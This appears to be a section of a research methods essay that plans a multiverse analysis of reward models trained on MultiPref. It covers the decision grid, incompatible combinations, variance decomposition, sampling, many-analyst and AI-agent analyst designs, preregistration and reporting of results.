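MultiPref is a good dataset for a first multiverse study because it records who gave each judgment and how strong the preference was. Each of its 10,461 comparisons has judgments from two crowdworkers and two experts. Outsiders can change the aggregation rule because Zhang and colleagues released the individual judgments in their work on diverging preferences, with the help of the dataset's creators.

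The following grid uses six decisions.

| Decision | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | All; all but the least reliable tenth; experts only | 3 |
| Aggregation rule | Every judgment; majority vote; average score | 3 |
| Ties | Drop; half a win for each answer; Davidson's formula | 3 |
| Preference strength | Equal weights; more weight for clear preferences | 2 |
| Length | All pairs; no very long pairs | 2 |
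| Base model | Llama 3.2 3B; Gemma 2 2B; Qwen2.5 3B | 3 |

Multiplying the options gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 324 specifications, or 972 training runs with three random seeds per specification.

These rules can assign very different labels to the same comparison. Suppose one expert clearly prefers A, the other expert declares a tie, and both crowdworkers slightly prefer B. A clear preference scores 2 and a slight one scores 1, with A positive and B negative. If the analyst drops ties, the rules produce the following training labels.

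| Raters and rule | Training label |
|---|---|
| All, every judgment with equal weights | A once, B twice |
| All, every judgment weighted by strength | A and B level |
| All, majority vote | B |
| All, average score | None, because the average is 0 |
| Experts only, majority vote | A |

Earlier work on MultiPref suggests that some of these options matter, although it measured performance rather than values. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each of the 227 raters is and gives unreliable ones less weight. With Llama-3-8B, this raised a policy's length-corrected win rate on a common benchmark from 36.7% to 41.1%. The result doesn't show whether the raters who lost influence were careless or just had unusual preferences.

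Ghafouri and colleagues list further options for inconsistent ratings, each of which would enlarge the grid. An analyst could exclude particular items instead of raters, or keep everything and give less weight to items whose ratings change with the wording.

The evidence on preference strength is mixed. When Kaufmann and colleagues used the strength that raters stated, the score on RewardBench 2 rose by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The score rose by 3.0 points when they instead inferred strength from agreement among the four raters.

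### Removing combinations that make no sense

*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers in many fields, recommends checking whole specifications as well as single options, because two options that are reasonable on their own can be unreasonable together. It also recommends publishing each rejected combination with the reason for rejecting it.

The MultiPref grid has one such problem. The scaled loss from NVIDIA's comparison multiplies the loss on each label by the strength of the preference. A tie has a strength of 0 and so gets no weight, which makes counting it as half a win the same as dropping it. It also leaves no ties for fitting Davidson's formula. Unless the analyst invents a weight for ties, only one of the three tie treatments makes sense with this loss. Removing the other two pairings eliminates 108 specifications and leaves 216, or 648 runs.

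The order of the steps can also matter. An analyst who removes unreliable raters before taking a majority vote may get a different label from one who takes the vote first and then discards the pairs those raters judged. This grid always removes raters first. Varying the order would add another decision.

### Better estimates and different questions

Short and colleagues call a specification defensible if a researcher could justify it in peer review as the only analysis. They call two defensible specifications equivalent if there is good reason, before seeing the results, to treat them as interchangeable for a stated purpose. Equivalent options are type E and stay in the multiverse. If two options are not equivalent, the less justifiable one is type N and is excluded. Unclear cases are type U, and analysts decide them one by one.

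How a choice is classified depends on the estimand. Majority voting is type N if the developer wants to predict a randomly chosen judgment, because it exaggerates the majority's share, but it is the natural choice if the developer wants to know which answer most raters prefer.

In the MultiPref grid, the choices about raters, aggregation and strength largely determine whose preferences count and how much, so they define 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 versions of the question. The choices about ties, length and base model mostly concern how to answer it. The grid therefore splits into 18 multiverses, one for each version. The nine that weight all labels equally have 18 specifications each, and the nine that give clear preferences more weight have 6 each.

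Some decisions could belong to either category. Dropping the least reliable tenth of raters gives a better estimate if those raters were careless, but changes whose preferences count if they belong to a minority. Dropping long pairs could remove most of the data on some subjects, even though it looks like a technical choice. These decisions are type U, and an analyst could report the results with and without them.

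Averaging makes sense only within one version of the question. If three reward models with different base models are all trained to predict the same raters' judgments, their average may be closer to the truth than any one of them. But suppose one model is trained on judgments split evenly between experts and crowdworkers, and another on the experts' judgments alone. If both models fit their data well, averaging their predictions gives experts three quarters of the influence. Nobody chose that weighting, and adding another experts-only specification would change it.

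Similarly, in the stock-market experiment, agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variance between agents for this hypothesis. Both results can be right because they measure different quantities, so their average of 0.75% is not a useful estimate of either.

A developer has to settle such questions with reasons. They might follow experts on whether medical advice is correct and all raters on whether its tone is kind. Jessica Hullman (2026), in the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, warns against using a multiverse as "a data-driven way to defer hard decisions". Hullman also sees no reason why researchers would agree more easily on a multiverse than on a single analysis. Rohrer and colleagues likewise expect that every researcher may end up with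 their own multiverse.

### What to measure, and how much is chance

The main outcome could be the gap between the scores of agency and communion words, which earlier experiments used to compare base models. The base model would probably have the largest effect on this outcome, because MultiPref has only about a tenth of the 100,000 pairs that seemed necessary to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma, and probably few of its comparisons contrast the two kinds of word.

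A second outcome should concern a preference on which the raters often disagree, such as whether a longer answer is better, because the data decisions have more room to change that preference. Testing only one of the two outcomes could mislead readers about which decisions matter.

Three seeds per specification provide a baseline for chance. Let s² be the variance between seeds, averaged over all specifications. Three runs say little about any one specification, but 216 sets of three give a good estimate of s². Each specification's average still contains some of this noise, so

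variance due to decisions ≈ variance of the averages − s²/3

If the specification averages have a standard deviation of 0.10, and individual seeds within a specification have a standard deviation of 0.15, then with three seeds per specification the estimated variance between specifications is 0.10² − 0.15²/3 = 0.0100 − 0.0075 = 0.0025. Three quarters of the apparent variance between specifications would come from chance differences between seeds.

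Seeds do not cover the luck of which prompts and raters ended up in the dataset. Miao and colleagues separate that kind of uncertainty from the choice of analysis with a standard formula:

Var(β̂) = E_M[Var_D(β̂ | M)] + Var_M(E_D[β̂ | M])

Here β̂ is the result, D the data and M the analysis. The first term is the average uncertainty from sampling the data, and the second is the variation between analyses. A team could estimate the first term by retraining each of a few specifications on, say, 20 random resamples of the prompts. Kaufmann and colleagues did something similar by training each method on MultiPref with 30 seeds and a different split of the data each time.

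### Dividing the variance among decisions

In a grid where every option for one decision appears equally often with every option for the other decisions, the variance divides exactly into a share for each decision and a share for interactions. Suppose the outcome is the score gap in favour of agency words, with the following results.

| Base model | Majority vote | Every judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.30 | 0.30 |
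| Gemma | −0.10 | 0.10 |

The overall average is 0.15 and the variance is 0.0275. The averages for the two base models are 0.30 and 0.00, each 0.15 from the overall average, so the base model contributes 0.15² = 0.0225, or 82% of the variance. The averages for the two aggregation rules are 0.10 and 0.20, so the aggregation rule contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, or 9%. The remaining 9% is the interaction, because the aggregation rule matters only for Gemma. A team that tested aggregation rules on Llama alone would conclude that the rules have no effect.

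Removing the incompatible combinations unbalances the MultiPref grid, but two parts of it are still balanced. The 162 specifications with equal weights cover every treatment of ties, and the 108 that drop ties cover both uses of preference strength. A team could divide the variance separately in each part.

The shares also depend on which options the study includes. Adding an unusual base model would raise the base model's share and lower the aggregation rule's share, even though the aggregation rule's effect stayed the same. Reporting the effect of each option in the original units avoids this problem.

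A team that cannot do all 648 runs can sample the grid. Random samples of 1% worked well in the earlier study of fairness, but 1% was about 614 models there and would be only two here. A sample of 72 specifications, balanced so that each option appears equally often, would give 36 models for each option of a two-option decision. If the outcome's standard deviation is s, the difference between the two options' averages has a standard error of about s × √(1/36 + 1/36) = 0.24s. A sample of this size would usually reveal a decision that shifts the outcome by a full standard deviation, but could easily miss one that shifts it by a quarter of that.

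Short and colleagues also describe machine-learning methods that predict the results of specifications nobody has run. A team using them should check the predictions against some runs it has set aside.

### Giving the data to many teams

A many-analyst study would reveal options that the designers of a grid had not considered. Each team could receive the individual judgments, return a processed set of training pairs, and state the quantity it was trying to estimate. One central group would then train all the reward models with the same base models, loss and seeds, so that differences between teams would come from their data decisions and not from their skill or budget for training. With 30 teams, three base models and three seeds, this would take 270 runs.

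In a second round, the organisers could assign every team the same estimand. If the results then moved much closer together, most of the original spread came from teams interpreting the question differently, as happened with the red-card data.

AI agents could do the same task as the human teams, to test directly whether the agents' choices resemble those of experts. The agents should come from several model families. They should also work in isolation, because in trial runs without it, Gao and Xiao's agents found and copied one another's outputs. Some agents should receive neutral instructions and others opposing beliefs, for instance about whether experts judge better than crowdworkers.

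Agents can also test whether a published description is complete. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one red-card team's documented specification and let them fill in the gaps. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented decisions mattered little. If agents followed the description of a preference dataset and produced reward models with clearly different values, the description would be missing something important.

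### Preregistering the grid

A team that trains hundreds of reward models could omit the options that contradict its conclusion without disclosing it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how easily this can happen when experiments are cheap. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it, under 2,430 specifications. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong effects in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as evidence of a general pattern.

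Under Vaccaro's template, researchers record exact model versions, settings, full prompts, exclusion rules and the main statistical test in advance. They also disclose what they tried during pilot testing and which analyses are exploratory. The template is for experiments on AI agents, so a team studying preference data would need to adapt it. Because MultiPref is already public, the team would register its plan before training the reward models instead of before collecting data, and would say which earlier results on MultiPref it had seen.

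The plan should also include

- the version of the dataset, the base models and the seeds
- every option, with its label as type E, N or U, and every rejected combination
- the main outcome, and the smallest difference that would matter in practice
- what happens to training runs that fail
- the rule for sampling the grid, if the team will not run all of it

The smallest difference that matters is the hardest item to specify, because no one has established how large a gap in a reward model's word scores must be for users of the trained policy to notice it. A team could first train policies with a few very different reward models, then register the threshold.

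### Reporting the results

In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), Hullman describes using Claude Code to run a multiverse analysis of one of their own papers, a study of how people label images with the help of AI predictions. Claude Code reproduced the original analysis and varied the statistical model much faster than a graduate student could have. But it first looked only at overall effects, although the paper's hypotheses were about specific conditions. It then summarised the multiverse by how often the results were significant. Hullman objects that this frequency has no clear meaning, because the specifications are not random draws from anything.

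The objection also limits what an m-value can show. Suppose a developer reports that a reward model trained on MultiPref favours agency words by 0.60, and only 4 of the 216 specifications give a gap at least that large. If every specification has equal weight, the m-value is 2 × 4/216 = 0.037. The calculation is valid once the weights are fixed, and it shows that the developer's result is unusual within this grid. It does not show that the result is 96% likely to be wrong, because those four specifications might be the only ones that answer the developer's question.

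Readers also need to see some of the alternatives. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people for their beliefs about a question, showed them AI-generated analyses, and asked again. People who saw only one analysis with an extreme result relied on it more than those who also saw alternatives, and they rarely thought of specific alternatives themselves. Those who saw several analyses ended with beliefs closer to the median result of the multiverse, which is not necessarily the right answer.

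Showing nine analyses instead of three brought little benefit. A report on MultiPref could therefore describe three contrasting specifications in detail and publish the other results as a searchable file. The three could be, for example, every judgment from all raters, a majority vote of all raters, and experts only.
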